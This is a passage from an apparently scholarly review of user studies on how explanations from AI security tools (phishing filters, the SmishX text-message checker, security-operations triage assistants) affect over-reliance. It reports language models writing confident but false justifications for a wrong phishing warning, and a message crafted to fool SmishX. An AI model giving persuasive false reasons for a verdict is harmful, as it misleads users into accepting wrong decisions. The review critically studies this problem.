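The researchers told participants that the study was testing a new email program. Participants played Alice, an employee who had just started using it, and had to read her messages and try the links. This cover story gave them an innocent reason to click, because people who know they are in a phishing study look for phishing. Alice's inbox contained 14 emails, two of them phishing. Clicking a phishing link opened a warning with a button for going back and a less prominent link for continuing to the site. The researchers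 also made a warning appear for one genuine email, which asked Alice to protect her Facebook account.

After a false alarm, a user who continues to the genuine site has correctly rejected wrong advice, while one who goes back has over-relied on the filter. More clicks through to the site therefore indicate greater resistance to wrong advice, a criterion Cau and colleagues state themselves. The measure is rough, since some people may have continued out of curiosity or because they were supposed to be trying links, and people lost nothing by going back.

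| Explanation | Clicked through, real phishing | Clicked through, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, feature-based | about 10% | 9.78% |
| Claude, feature-based | 7.48% | about 14% |
| Llama, feature-based | 14.62% | 14.43% |
| Both models, feature-based | 11.03% | 14.06% |
| Both models, counterfactual | 12.04% | 10.00% |

Cau and colleagues don't state the two figures marked "about", but they follow from the other rates in the paper.

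At least 85% of people who got the false alarm obeyed it, whatever explanation they saw. With the handwritten explanations, people were about equally likely to continue whether the warning was right or wrong. If we count going back as accepting the verdict, d' is about 0.15 for the models' feature-based explanations and −0.11 for their counterfactual ones. Both values are close to zero, so people hardly distinguished right warnings from wrong ones. Claude's feature-based explanations had the highest d', about 0.35, but that could easily be chance. All of these values depend on a single false alarm, so they partly reflect how people felt about one Facebook email.

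Cau and colleagues write in their abstract that counterfactual explanations "diminished false-positive rates". The wording of a warning doesn't affect a filter's false-positive rate, so they must mean the fall in clicks after the false alarm, from 14.06% to 10.00%. By their own criterion, this fall is a bad result, because more people obeyed a warning that was wrong. They still recommend counterfactuals for settings such as finance, where false alarms disrupt work, but if the effect were real, counterfactuals would make that disruption worse.

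However, this difference may be due to chance, since it was far from statistically significant (p = 0.288). The percentages and test result are consistent with 27 clicks on 192 false alarms for feature-based explanations and 19 on 190 for counterfactuals, a difference of eight clicks. The small advantage of feature-based explanations on real phishing was even less convincing (p = 0.724). The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer either style.

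### Why the false alarm was convincing

The link in the Facebook email was labelled "protect your account" and led to a page on Facebook's real domain. Claude's feature-based explanation didn't show the address. It described the label as a trick attackers use to make people think they are going to Facebook when they aren't, which could lead to a stolen password. Llama's feature-based explanation showed the address but falsely called it "an imitation of the original Facebook link".

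Both counterfactual explanations showed an address on Facebook's own domain, so a reader who understood web addresses could have seen that the filter was wrong. But the address also contained the word "hacked", and the explanations described what a safe link would have looked like. Someone who didn't know which part of an address identifies its owner would probably have become more suspicious.

This one-sidedness came partly from the prompts, which Cau and colleagues adapted from *APOLLO*. For a feature-based explanation, they asked the model to describe a suspicious feature, explain the hazard and end with the consequences of a successful attack, in at most 50 words. These instructions are sensible for writing a persuasive warning, but they leave no room for evidence that the email is genuine. An earlier prompt asked the model for the probability that the email was phishing, but the explanations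 that participants read didn't include it.

Cau and colleagues checked the models' explanations by hand to keep out made-up claims. They could do this fairly easily for the phishing emails, but the Facebook link was genuine, so every convincing reason to avoid it had to be false or misleading. A filter in everyday use would have the same problem whenever it flagged a genuine email and used a language model to justify the warning.

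### Clear writing and obedience

Participants found Llama's explanations easier to understand than the handwritten ones, a statistically significant difference for both styles. Yet people who saw Llama's feature-based explanations clicked through warnings about real phishing most often, at a rate of 14.62% compared with 7.48% for Claude's. Cau and colleagues call this the "Readability-Security Paradox" and suggest that Llama's neutral tone made the danger seem less serious. They advise designers to have models spell out severe consequences.

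The difference between Claude and Llama was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.084), and the paper gives slightly different click rates, 8.90% and 14.29%, when it reports that test. Still, Llama's gain in clarity brought no measurable gain in protection, which is a reason not to judge explanations by how clear people say they are.

Spelling out severe consequences may well reduce clicks on phishing, but it would probably reduce clicks after false alarms too. Some of Cau and colleagues' other results suggest this. Among people who saw Llama's feature-based explanations, those who trusted the warning more were less likely to click through the false alarm. People who reported more mental effort also clicked less, both on real phishing and on the false alarm. These results look more like general caution than better judgement, although they come from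 a long series of statistical tests, some of which would show an association by chance.

Cau and colleagues also argue that the content of the explanations influenced people's decisions, not just the presence of a warning. Participants who saw Claude's explanations and avoided a phishing link often cited details from them, while those who clicked often dismissed the warning as a false alarm. But people who have to justify a decision afterwards may cite whatever they have just read. All five groups saw explanations, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without them. Greco's comparison with generic warnings is better evidence on that point.

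The paper also concludes that Claude can replace human experts without weakening protection. Claude's feature-based explanations had an overall click rate of 9.39%, compared with 9.94% for the handwritten ones, and the difference wasn't significant. That doesn't prove the two are equally good. To show that Claude is no worse, researchers would have to set the largest loss of protection they would accept and then rule out anything larger. The data on the handwritten explanations also came from Greco's earlier study, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between Claude's explanations and the experts'. Claude is probably good enough to be useful, and it is much cheaper, but this is little evidence of whether it helps people catch a filter's mistakes.

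### A wrong verdict on a text message

In *Can You Walk Me Through It?*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested reliance more directly with SmishX, a system that judges whether text messages are phishing. SmishX follows any link to its final destination, looks up the domain's registration date, takes a screenshot of the page and searches for the real website of any company named in the message. A language model, GPT-4o, then gives a verdict, its reasons and some advice in up to four sentences.

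In the first study, 125 people judged five phishing messages and five genuine ones, each before and after reading SmishX's explanation. Their overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8%. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 97.1% on phishing messages and from 59.4% to 88.5% on genuine ones, so most of the improvement came from people accepting genuine messages they had at first suspected.

SmishX was right about all ten messages, so anyone who copied its verdicts without reading the reasons would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues didn't include a group that saw only the verdict. The first study therefore shows that a verdict with an explanation persuades people, but not how much the explanation contributed.

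In the second study, another 50 people judged the same ten messages and an eleventh that the researchers had written to fool SmishX. The eleventh message thanked the reader for signing up to a cryptocurrency service, gave a verification code and included a shortened link to a phishing site. Because the message didn't name a company, SmishX had no official website to compare with the link and wrongly classified the message as legitimate.

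Before they saw this verdict, 24 of the 50 people had correctly called the message phishing. After reading SmishX's explanation, only six of them kept that answer. That is a score of 0.25 on Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative self-reliance, compared with about 0.7 in their hotel-review experiment. Of those six, two pointed to odd wording, two distrusted the shortened link, one didn't recognise the service and one gave no particular reason.

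The same 50 people corrected at least 80% of their wrong answers on the other ten messages, where SmishX was right. So they changed their answers to match SmishX's about as often when it was wrong (75%) as when it was right. We would expect this if the explanations persuaded people without helping them judge when SmishX was right. The 75% comes from only 24 people and one message, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. The message was also unusually hard, because the researchers had designed it to contain few clues.

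Unlike an ordinary email filter, SmishX also explains why it considers a message harmless, which can give a suspicious user reasons to trust it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the system could report that it hadn't found enough evidence of phishing, rather than call the message legitimate, and advise people to use the company's official website or app. This more cautious wording might prevent some of the most harmful mistakes, but they haven't tested it, and it could also undo part of the improvement on genuine messages.

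Using SmishX also increased people's trust in it. On a five-point scale, participants in the first study rated their trust in AI at 3.50 beforehand and their trust in SmishX at 4.26 afterwards. The higher trust was reasonable after ten correct verdicts, but those verdicts can't have prepared participants for a wrong one. Only 28 of the 125 participants opened the longer report behind the short explanation.

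### Learning from correct warnings

The best evidence for teaching comes from *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh, 2025), which presents PhishXplain, a browser extension that takes over after the browser's own protection flags a website. A small language model on the user's computer looks for up to four suspicious features from a list of 26, such as spelling mistakes or requests for inappropriate information. The extension then shows the user a screenshot of the site with each feature outlined and briefly explained.

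These explanations aren't faithful in the sense used earlier, because the browser may have flagged the site for being on a blocklist, while PhishXplain searches the page for things a person could notice. This is probably an advantage for teaching, since people can look for a misspelled address on the next site they visit but can't consult a blocklist from memory. The explanations do have to describe features that are really on the page. When the researchers checked 1,368 features that PhishXplain had pointed out on real phishing sites, about 96% were correct.

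In the user study, 150 people looked at four phishing sites. Half saw PhishXplain's warnings and half saw a generic browser warning, and everyone had to write down why each site was phishing. They then judged screenshots of eight new sites, four phishing and four genuine, without any warnings.

| | After explained warnings | After generic warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites recognised | 87% | 60% |
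| Genuine sites recognised | 74% | 65% |

On average, people who had seen explained warnings judged 6.44 of the eight sites correctly, compared with a reported 5.16 for the others. The improvement on phishing sites was statistically significant, but the smaller one on genuine sites wasn't (p = 0.055). There was no sign that the explanations had made people suspicious of everything, which would have lowered their scores on genuine sites (the second row of the table).

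People who knew least about security benefited most, scoring an average of 6.8 after explained warnings and 5.0 after generic ones. The most knowledgeable participants scored over 7 either way. This matters for over-reliance because Lit and colleagues' participants followed bad advice most readily when they didn't know enough to question it. If explanations give novices some of that knowledge, novices might eventually become better at overruling a filter.

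The PhishXplain study doesn't show that explanations reduce over-reliance, because every warning in it was correct and participants never had a chance to reject a wrong one. Saha Roy and colleagues write in their introduction that warnings with explanations increased immediate compliance, but at that stage of the study they recorded only people's written reasons, not whether anyone would have left the site.

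People may also learn less from the explanations outside the experiment. The researchers tested them a few minutes after the warnings, on new phishing sites chosen to have features similar to those in the warnings. Writing down reasons for each warning probably made people study the explanations more carefully than they would while browsing. We don't know how much they would have remembered a month later, or how well they would have spotted an unfamiliar trick.

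### Evidence without a verdict

*I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible* (Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea, 2021) describes a report that gives ordinary users the kind of information experts look up about a link. It covers things such as the domain's age and popularity, whether the page appears in search results and whether the address contains a known trick, with green, yellow or red beside each item. The report gives no overall verdict, so users have to decide for themselves whether the link is safe.

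In one test, 153 people each judged six links after reading which company they were supposed to be visiting. One group got the full report, one got a summary, and a control group saw the link with its domain highlighted.

| | Full report | Summary | Domain highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 93% | 83% | 65% |
| Safe links called malicious | 12% | 23% | 44% |
| Malicious links called safe | 5% | 11% | 26% |

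Both kinds of error fell, so the report improved people's judgement instead of just making them more cautious or more relaxed. This shows that ordinary users can make good use of evidence if someone explains what it means. It isn't calibration in the strict sense, because people had no verdict to accept or reject, and it isn't teaching, because they still had the report in front of them. Part of the full report's advantage may have come from practice, because people in that group first answered ten questions about a sample report. But the summary group had no practice and still did much better than the control group.

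The report takes time and attention to read, and Althobaiti and colleagues recommend it for people who already have doubts about a link, not for everyone. Its colours can also mislead people who treat any red item as proof of phishing. When the researchers generated reports for thousands of real links, 88.0% of the phishing links had at least one red item, but so did 30.2% of the safe ones.

One link in the experiment, a genuine Microsoft address, tested how people deal with such misleading evidence. According to the report, its domain looked like an imitation of Microsoft's name and didn't match the top search results. Of the people with the full report, 73% still judged the link safe, compared with 64% of the control group and 50% of those with the summary. With about 25 people per group, these differences could be due to chance.

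Even so, the false warning signs didn't mislead most readers of the full report, whereas three-quarters of the people who had correctly suspected SmishX's eleventh message gave up their suspicion. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but one possible reason is that the report also contained evidence that a link was genuine, such as the popularity of its domain. People chose that popularity as what had influenced them most about the Microsoft link.

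## Explanations shown to security professionals

Explanations should help security professionals more than ordinary users, because professionals usually know what a correct firewall setting or a genuine web address looks like and can check an explanation against that knowledge. Many of the people who followed bad advice in earlier experiments lacked it. However, analysts' comments about explanations have been more encouraging than their actual use of them.

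### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. They recruited people through forums, professional networks and referrals, and required at least a year of SOC experience. Nine of the interviewees did triage, eleven responded to incidents, and four were senior analysts or threat hunters, who search for attacks that triggered no alert. The researchers showed survey respondents screenshots of two dashboards with feature contributions, confidence scores and attack timelines, and asked which formats they found most trustworthy or easiest to act on. Some interviewees also judged sample explanations that a GPT model had written for realistic alerts.

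Analysts mostly wanted a short summary, the signs of an attack and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions during live work, and one said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." This is a problem for tools that only attach LIME or SHAP output to each alert, since a list of contributions gives analysts neither a summary nor a next step.

Participants also wanted context. One manager said that a confidence score would mean more if it came with an explanation of how the tool had reached it, such as the logs or past incidents behind a figure of 92%. Another participant complained that a popular detection product had no information about the organisation it was protecting. It might lack details of what a machine was used for, what job its user did or what activity was normal there.

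Rastogi and colleagues combined the interviews into what they call a Trust-Explainability curve. They coded how much detail each analyst discussed and how much trust they expressed, then averaged the trust scores for low, medium and high detail. Trust tended to peak at medium detail. They propose a system called CORTEX that would follow this pattern, giving brief explanations for triage and more detail to senior staff.

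The curve roughly indicates how much analysts want to read, which could easily differ from how much they need to read to catch a mistake. A two-line summary might earn the most trust because it leaves out the detail that would have made an analyst suspicious. Rastogi and colleagues warn that junior analysts might blindly trust an authoritative-looking explanation that they don't fully understand.

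### Why accepting a less accurate tool is risky

Participants were also consistently willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This can be sensible, because a less accurate tool may be more useful than a more accurate one if analysts can spot mistakes only in the first.

Suppose an analyst uses a tool that gets 95 of 100 alerts right but gives no reasons, and she accepts all of its verdicts. A second tool gets 90 right and explains each verdict. If she never rejects a right verdict from the second tool, she has to catch five of its ten mistakes to do as well as she did with the first. If she rejects two right verdicts, she has to catch seven mistakes. If she rejects more than five, she will do worse than with the first tool even if she catches every mistake.

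People in the experiments described so far have rarely been very good at telling a tool's mistakes from its successes. So an analyst who prefers a tool that explains its verdicts, because the reasons sound relevant, is likely to feel better informed but accept more wrong verdicts.

Relevant evidence can accompany a wrong verdict as easily as a right one. In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, the logs for a user called jsmith show two failed attempts to log in to the company's network from an outside address, a successful third attempt and, within two minutes, a suspiciously large data transfer. These entries could come from an attacker with a stolen password, or from an employee who mistyped her password in a hotel and then moved some large files. If a tool labelled the activity an attack and cited the failed logins and the transfer, its explanation would be relevant, true and backed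 by the logs in both cases.

An analyst could settle the question by finding out whether jsmith was travelling or had used that address before. The request for context is a better sign than the willingness to accept lower accuracy, because context often distinguishes the two cases.

What participants were agreeing to is somewhat ambiguous. An analyst could accept a less accurate tool as part of the job without accepting its wrong verdicts, for example by checking every alert carefully. We can't tell from a survey and interviews whether analysts would do this or accept the wrong verdicts.

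### A controlled test on domain blocking

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, measured the effect of explanations on 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity. The participants used an AI tool to help them decide whether to block possibly malicious domains. Each person saw only one version of the tool, and the researchers compared the groups on trust, usability, perceived task load (how demanding people found the work) and performance with the tool's help.

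Participants reported lower trust after working with the tool with explanations. They found the work no more demanding and performed no better.

The drop in trust is surprising because practitioners are thought to want explanations. *Navigating Autonomy*, by Roch, Sievers and colleagues, reports interviews with 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, about what AI tools should do for them, and the later paper notes that practitioners ask for AI decisions they can understand. The drop also contrasts with the results for SmishX, whose ordinary users trusted the system more after reading its explanations of text messages.

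Based on participants' comments, Roch and colleagues suggest that people with subject knowledge apply their own criteria. Explanations may also create doubt by exposing the tool's decision boundary, the point at which its verdict changes from harmless to malicious. Suppose a tool blocks a domain partly because it is 28 days old, and would have allowed it at 31 days. An analyst knows that nothing important happens to a domain when it turns a month old, so the rule looks arbitrary to her once she sees it, though it may work well on average. Someone with no views about domain ages would have no reason to object.

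This seems plausible to me as an account of the lower trust, but it doesn't settle whether the lower trust was a good thing.

The abstract reports overall performance without separating doubt about wrong verdicts, which helps, from doubt about right ones, which does harm. These invented figures for a tool that gets 80 of 100 domains right show that very different patterns of reliance can produce the same overall score.

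| | No explanation | Explanation that raises doubt | Explanation that persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 64 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 25% | 15% |

The lower trust that Roch and colleagues found would fit the middle column best. But their title suggests that people kept relying on the tool, and Lit and colleagues' study showed that people can distrust advice and still follow it. If that happened here too, the explanations changed little beyond how people felt about the tool.

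### Other reasons for the lack of improvement

The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If the 139 people formed two equal groups, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would have had to raise the average score by about 5 points to be detected that reliably.

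A benefit of that size is hard to reach if a tool makes few mistakes. If each person judges 20 domains and the tool is wrong about two of them, even explanations that cut the over-reliance rate from 50% to 25% would prevent only half a mistake per person on average, raising accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If the tool were wrong about ten of the 20, the same improvement would raise accuracy by 12.5 points and be easy to detect.

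The format of the explanation could also be responsible. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of explanation styles for security assistants, recommends counterfactuals and other explanations that experienced analysts can manipulate. The recommendation is tentative because the study used simulated tasks and fairly few participants. It is also hard to reconcile with Roch and colleagues' account of the lower trust, because a counterfactual shows the decision boundary more plainly than any other kind of explanation. An analyst who learns that three more days would have changed the verdict may find this useful, or may conclude that the tool is silly.

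An explanation in any format helps little if it lacks the evidence that would settle the case. Liu and colleagues found that customers of a large security vendor often disputed a blocked domain by explaining what the domain was for. A detector that judges domains by age and spelling doesn't have that information, so its explanation could be faithful and easy to read and still not help the analyst decide the case.

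Missing evidence seems the most important of these possibilities in practice, because it would persist in a larger experiment that included more mistakes. It is also consistent with what Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees said about tools that lack information about the organisation.

### Confident wording and early mistakes

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied how people's reliance on a triage tool changes during a session. Participants worked through alerts in a simulated security operations centre (SOC), where an AI tool recommended a priority and severity for each alert, with a brief explanation. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others borderline or misleading. The researchers logged decisions, response times and overrides, and occasionally asked participants to explain their reasoning. Participants were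 familiar with technical systems and alerts, but not all of them were SOC analysts.

Some participants gradually accepted more of the tool's recommendations, spent less time on them and began to call their decisions "obvious". Others saw a bad recommendation early on and stayed sceptical, checking by hand and overriding the tool even after it had improved. Few participants returned to a more balanced approach once they had settled into either habit.

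Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations in assertive language than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when they justified their decisions. The tone sometimes persuaded even people who had been sceptical. Participants moved towards automatic acceptance faster after a run of high-confidence recommendations, and more slowly when the confidence levels varied more.

An analyst can reasonably rely on a tool's confident tone if the tool sounds confident more often when it is right. Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 alerts, and uses assertive wording for 90% of its right verdicts but only 30% of its wrong ones. Of its 78 assertive verdicts, 72 (92%) are right, compared with only 8 of its 22 hedged ones (36%). An analyst who accepted the assertive verdicts and rejected the hedged ones would do better than the tool alone. But if the tool were equally assertive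 about right and wrong verdicts, 80% of the assertive ones would be right, the same as its overall accuracy, so the tone wouldn't help her decide which to accept.

A language model can write confidently whatever the evidence, so designers would have to tie the wording to a tested measure of reliability. Just telling the model to hedge more would make people slower to accept all of its advice, right or wrong.

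Malamas and Koutras's findings are suggestive, but the study's design makes them hard to interpret. They give no sample size or significance tests when describing the participants and results. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same behaviour from the tool. If so, everyone received the same early mistakes, and the people who "encountered" one were presumably those who noticed it. These people may have been more knowledgeable or more careful from the start, which could explain why they kept checking.

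The shared sequence raises a similar doubt about the effect of wording. If every participant saw the same wording for a given alert, assertive and hedged recommendations were attached to different alerts, and some may have been easier to believe. Malamas and Koutras say that the effect held when alert quality stayed the same, but a stronger test would show identical alerts to two groups and change only the wording.

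The tool got better during the session, so people who accepted more of its later recommendations were partly responding to a real improvement and not necessarily over-relying on it. The sceptics who kept overriding it made the clearer mistake.

### Explanations as extra work and as cover

Explanations take time to read and check. For *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (2025), Singh and Mulgund interviewed 12 people, including threat intelligence analysts, engineers who build detection rules, and chief information security officers. "Infobesity" is their word for information overload. They developed their theory from the interviews rather than testing an existing one.

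Singh and Mulgund conclude that explanations shift analysts' attention from raw events to the tool's account of them. Analysts read confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the data came from, and then have to verify them. Singh and Mulgund call this burden "explanation load" and say that explainable AI redistributes mental effort without removing it.

This may still be consistent with Roch and colleagues' finding that explanations didn't make the work feel more demanding. If explanations replace one kind of reading with another, the total amount of reading could stay about the same. Roch and colleagues also measured a single kind of decision, while Singh and Mulgund's interviewees described whole jobs, in which evidence trails can be much longer.

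The shift of attention matters for over-reliance because an analyst who studies the explanation mainly sees the information the tool selected. In the jsmith example, she might spend five minutes confirming the failed logins and the transfer but never check whether jsmith was travelling.

Singh and Mulgund also found that scrutiny from others affects when people override a tool. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes professionals asking both whether the AI was right and whether a decision would stand up to regulators, lawyers or internal auditors. Organisations handle disagreements through second opinions, dual approvals and written records of overrides. The article reports 32 interviews, perhaps because the project had grown, but according to its note, AI wrote the story and a member of staff edited it.

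Such procedures could make analysts more likely to accept the tool's advice. If an analyst has to write a justification and find a second approver whenever she overrides a verdict, but can accept one with a click, accepting is less work. It is also easier to defend, because if the alert turns out to be a real attack, she can point to the explanation that persuaded her. The same procedures can also discourage acceptance, since an analyst may refuse to act on a recommendation whose reasoning she couldn't defend to an auditor. The interviews don't show which effect is larger.

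*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* treats explanations as evidence of due diligence and recommends that software record which ones an analyst viewed before acting. Such a record would be useful after an incident, but it would show only that the analyst had opened the explanations. Analysts who knew about the record might open explanations just to have the viewing logged.

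A second opinion is more promising, provided the second person looks at different evidence. Two analysts who each independently catch half of a tool's mistakes will together catch three-quarters of them. But analysts who read the same persuasive rationale will tend to miss the same mistakes, so the second may add very little.

### What analysts did with explanations at work

In a pilot at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues recorded what analysts did when explanations were available in their ordinary tools. They added unobtrusive data collection to the analysts' cybersecurity software, so they didn't have to rely on what analysts remembered or chose to report. They reported on the pilot in 2022, before language models had spread through SOCs.

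Analysts made little use of the explanation tools, and the tools didn't improve the accuracy of their decisions. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that developers need to consider who the users are, how and where they work, and how inclined they are to trust explanations.

The low use is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm in Rastogi and colleagues' survey, although the two groups of analysts saw different explanations several years apart. People who answer a survey about explainable AI may also be more interested in it than their colleagues. Survey respondents imagine an explanation at its best, while analysts at work have to decide whether a particular explanation is worth opening when other alerts are waiting. The interviewees who said they ignored long explanations during triage were probably a better guide to actual use.

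Low use also limits what the pilot can show about accuracy. Suppose analysts opened an explanation for one alert in ten, and this raised their accuracy on those alerts from 80% to 90%. Overall accuracy would rise by one percentage point, which a pilot study could easily miss. The explanations might therefore have helped the analysts who read them.

Comparing analysts' accuracy on alerts with and without an opened explanation wouldn't show whether explanations help. Analysts may open explanations mainly for the alerts that puzzle them, so they could be less accurate on those alerts than on the rest even if every explanation helped.

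## When people check an explanation before accepting it

An explanation can expose a wrong verdict only if somebody checks it, and checking takes time. The Sandia analysts who rarely opened their explanation tools may have expected to learn too little to justify the effort. In experiments outside security, explanations sometimes made people accept more wrong advice and sometimes less. The difference seems to depend largely on how much work a check took and what it could reveal.

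### What a check is worth

Someone who wants to save time overall should check a verdict if

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the effort checking takes.

Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a check reveals 80% of its errors, and each error caught saves an hour. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60, or 2.4 minutes. If checking takes five minutes, an analyst who checks 100 verdicts spends 500 minutes to save 240, so she would lose less time by accepting them all, even though some are wrong.

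| Situation | p | q | L | Worth of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 80% | 60 min | 2.4 min |
| Persuasive text makes errors seem rare | 1% (believed) | 80% | 60 min | 29 sec |
| Explanation leaves out the contrary evidence | 5% | 20% | 60 min | 36 sec |
| A missed error costs ten hours | 5% | 80% | 600 min | 24 min |

A persuasive explanation makes the analyst think the tool is less likely to be wrong, although the tool makes just as many mistakes as before. She may then skip a one-minute check that was still worth making. A link to the original log entry instead reduces the time a check takes. If it cuts a five-minute check to 30 seconds, checking every verdict becomes worthwhile. This illustrates Fok and Weld's argument that explanations should help people verify an answer.

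A one-sided explanation reduces q, and a link doesn't help much if it leads only to the evidence that supports the verdict.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a check will lead someone to reject a right verdict. If that happened with 5% of right verdicts and lost ten minutes each time, the 2.4 minutes would fall to about 1.9. The formula also counts all losses as if they fell on one person. An analyst spends her own time on a check, while her employer bears most of the loss from a missed attack, so she may reasonably check less than her employer would like.

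### Why experiments disagree

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh effort and benefits like these when deciding whether to engage with an explanation. In their five studies, a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn. In the formula, a simpler explanation lowers c and a larger reward raises L.

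These studies show that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. But mazes are a favourable case, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit, whereas an analyst can't tell whether a login was malicious just by looking at it closely.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used tasks that are harder to check. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions.

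People using the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations added no measurable benefit beyond that of showing its confidence score. On beer reviews, average accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting its answer. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on both the beer reviews and the law-school questions.

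Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of these mistakes involved reviews that people found easy, and suggest that participants who saw the AI make obvious errors learned to rely on it less. In that case q would be high, because participants could recognise an error once they looked, and their estimate of p would rise.

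Bansal and colleagues also asked participants how they had used the AI's information. In the answers they analysed, 138 participants mentioned using the explanation. Only 17 mentioned using it to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said it helped them read faster. Readers who use an explanation to skim a review save time, but they may miss the sentence that would have shown that the AI was wrong.

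One way to give people evidence against the AI's answer is to also show the case for its second choice whenever its confidence is low. When this was tried, people agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy didn't measurably improve. A more balanced explanation may not be enough, because people who doubt the AI's answer still have to work out the right one.

### Feeling informed about a car's price

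The more recent *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) reports that explanations have two opposing effects. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their initial answer after seeing the AI's. About half also saw an explanation, calculated with SHAP, of which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. The researchers manipulated the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

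People who rated the AI as more transparent also tended to think it was more competent and more responsible for the outcome. People who held these beliefs more strongly switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often. When Matschak and colleagues controlled for these beliefs, people who rated the AI as more transparent made fewer such switches. They conclude that transparency can encourage scrutiny but can also lead people to accept the AI's mistakes, because they trust it and see it as responsible.

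The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence that explanations are to blame is weak. The published correlations imply that, over the 12 cars, people who saw explanations switched to a wrong answer about 0.29 more times on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). They switched to a right answer about 0.08 more times. The stronger results concern how transparent the AI seemed to people, which the researchers didn't assign at random. Participants filled in the questionnaire after judging all 12 cars, so those who had often followed the AI may have rated it more highly to justify doing so.

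Still, security tools often give the kind of explanation used in this experiment, and the argument about the effort of checking suggests why it might not help. Someone who knows little about cars can't judge whether an estimate is right just from knowing that the car's mileage lowered it. Roch and colleagues' participants may have had the same problem with domains.

### Making people think before they accept

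An interface can make people stop and think when they would otherwise skip checks. Buçinca and colleagues tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It explained its suggestions by estimating how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

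Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions, and found no significant differences between them. The table combines the three and shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forced thinking |
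|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced over-reliance, although people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than those who never saw its advice. It didn't improve overall accuracy. A rough calculation from the table suggests that when the AI was right, people who saw its advice immediately were correct about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for those who had to think first. This loss largely offset the gain from rejecting more wrong advice.

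The experiment shows that an explanation on the screen is a weak safeguard against over-reliance if people can accept the advice without thinking. It doesn't show that explanations caused the over-reliance, because everyone in these results who got advice also got an explanation.

When the AI was wrong, people also did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses a security tool by asking analysts which they prefer could therefore pick the one that does least to prevent over-reliance.

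The benefit may depend on who uses the interface. Among people who said they enjoyed mental effort, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been chance. People who enjoyed mental effort also did much better on the task overall, but Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between such groups in their loan experiment. This evidence doesn't yet justify designing different interfaces for different personalities.

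Forced delays also slow down a busy SOC. Waiting 30 seconds for advice on each of 400 alerts would take more than three hours. By the formula, delays make more sense for a few decisions with a large L, such as closing an alert on a server that holds customer data.

### A forced check of the link

Thinking harder doesn't help if people think about the wrong thing. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), by Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, shows this clearly in an experiment on phishing links. The study had 2,673 participants in the United States, Germany and Japan, but the figures below come from the 1,573 Americans. They played employees dealing with a mix of genuine and phishing emails.

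One group could open links as usual. Another had to complete a short task about each link first, such as highlighting the domain or typing the domain they expected to visit. If the answer didn't match the link's real destination, a warning showed the mismatch and asked whether they wanted to continue. The warning gave no verdict on whether the link was phishing.

Two other groups faced simpler obstacles. One group had to confirm that they wanted to visit the address. The other had to drag the pieces of the address into place, which took effort, but they couldn't get it wrong.

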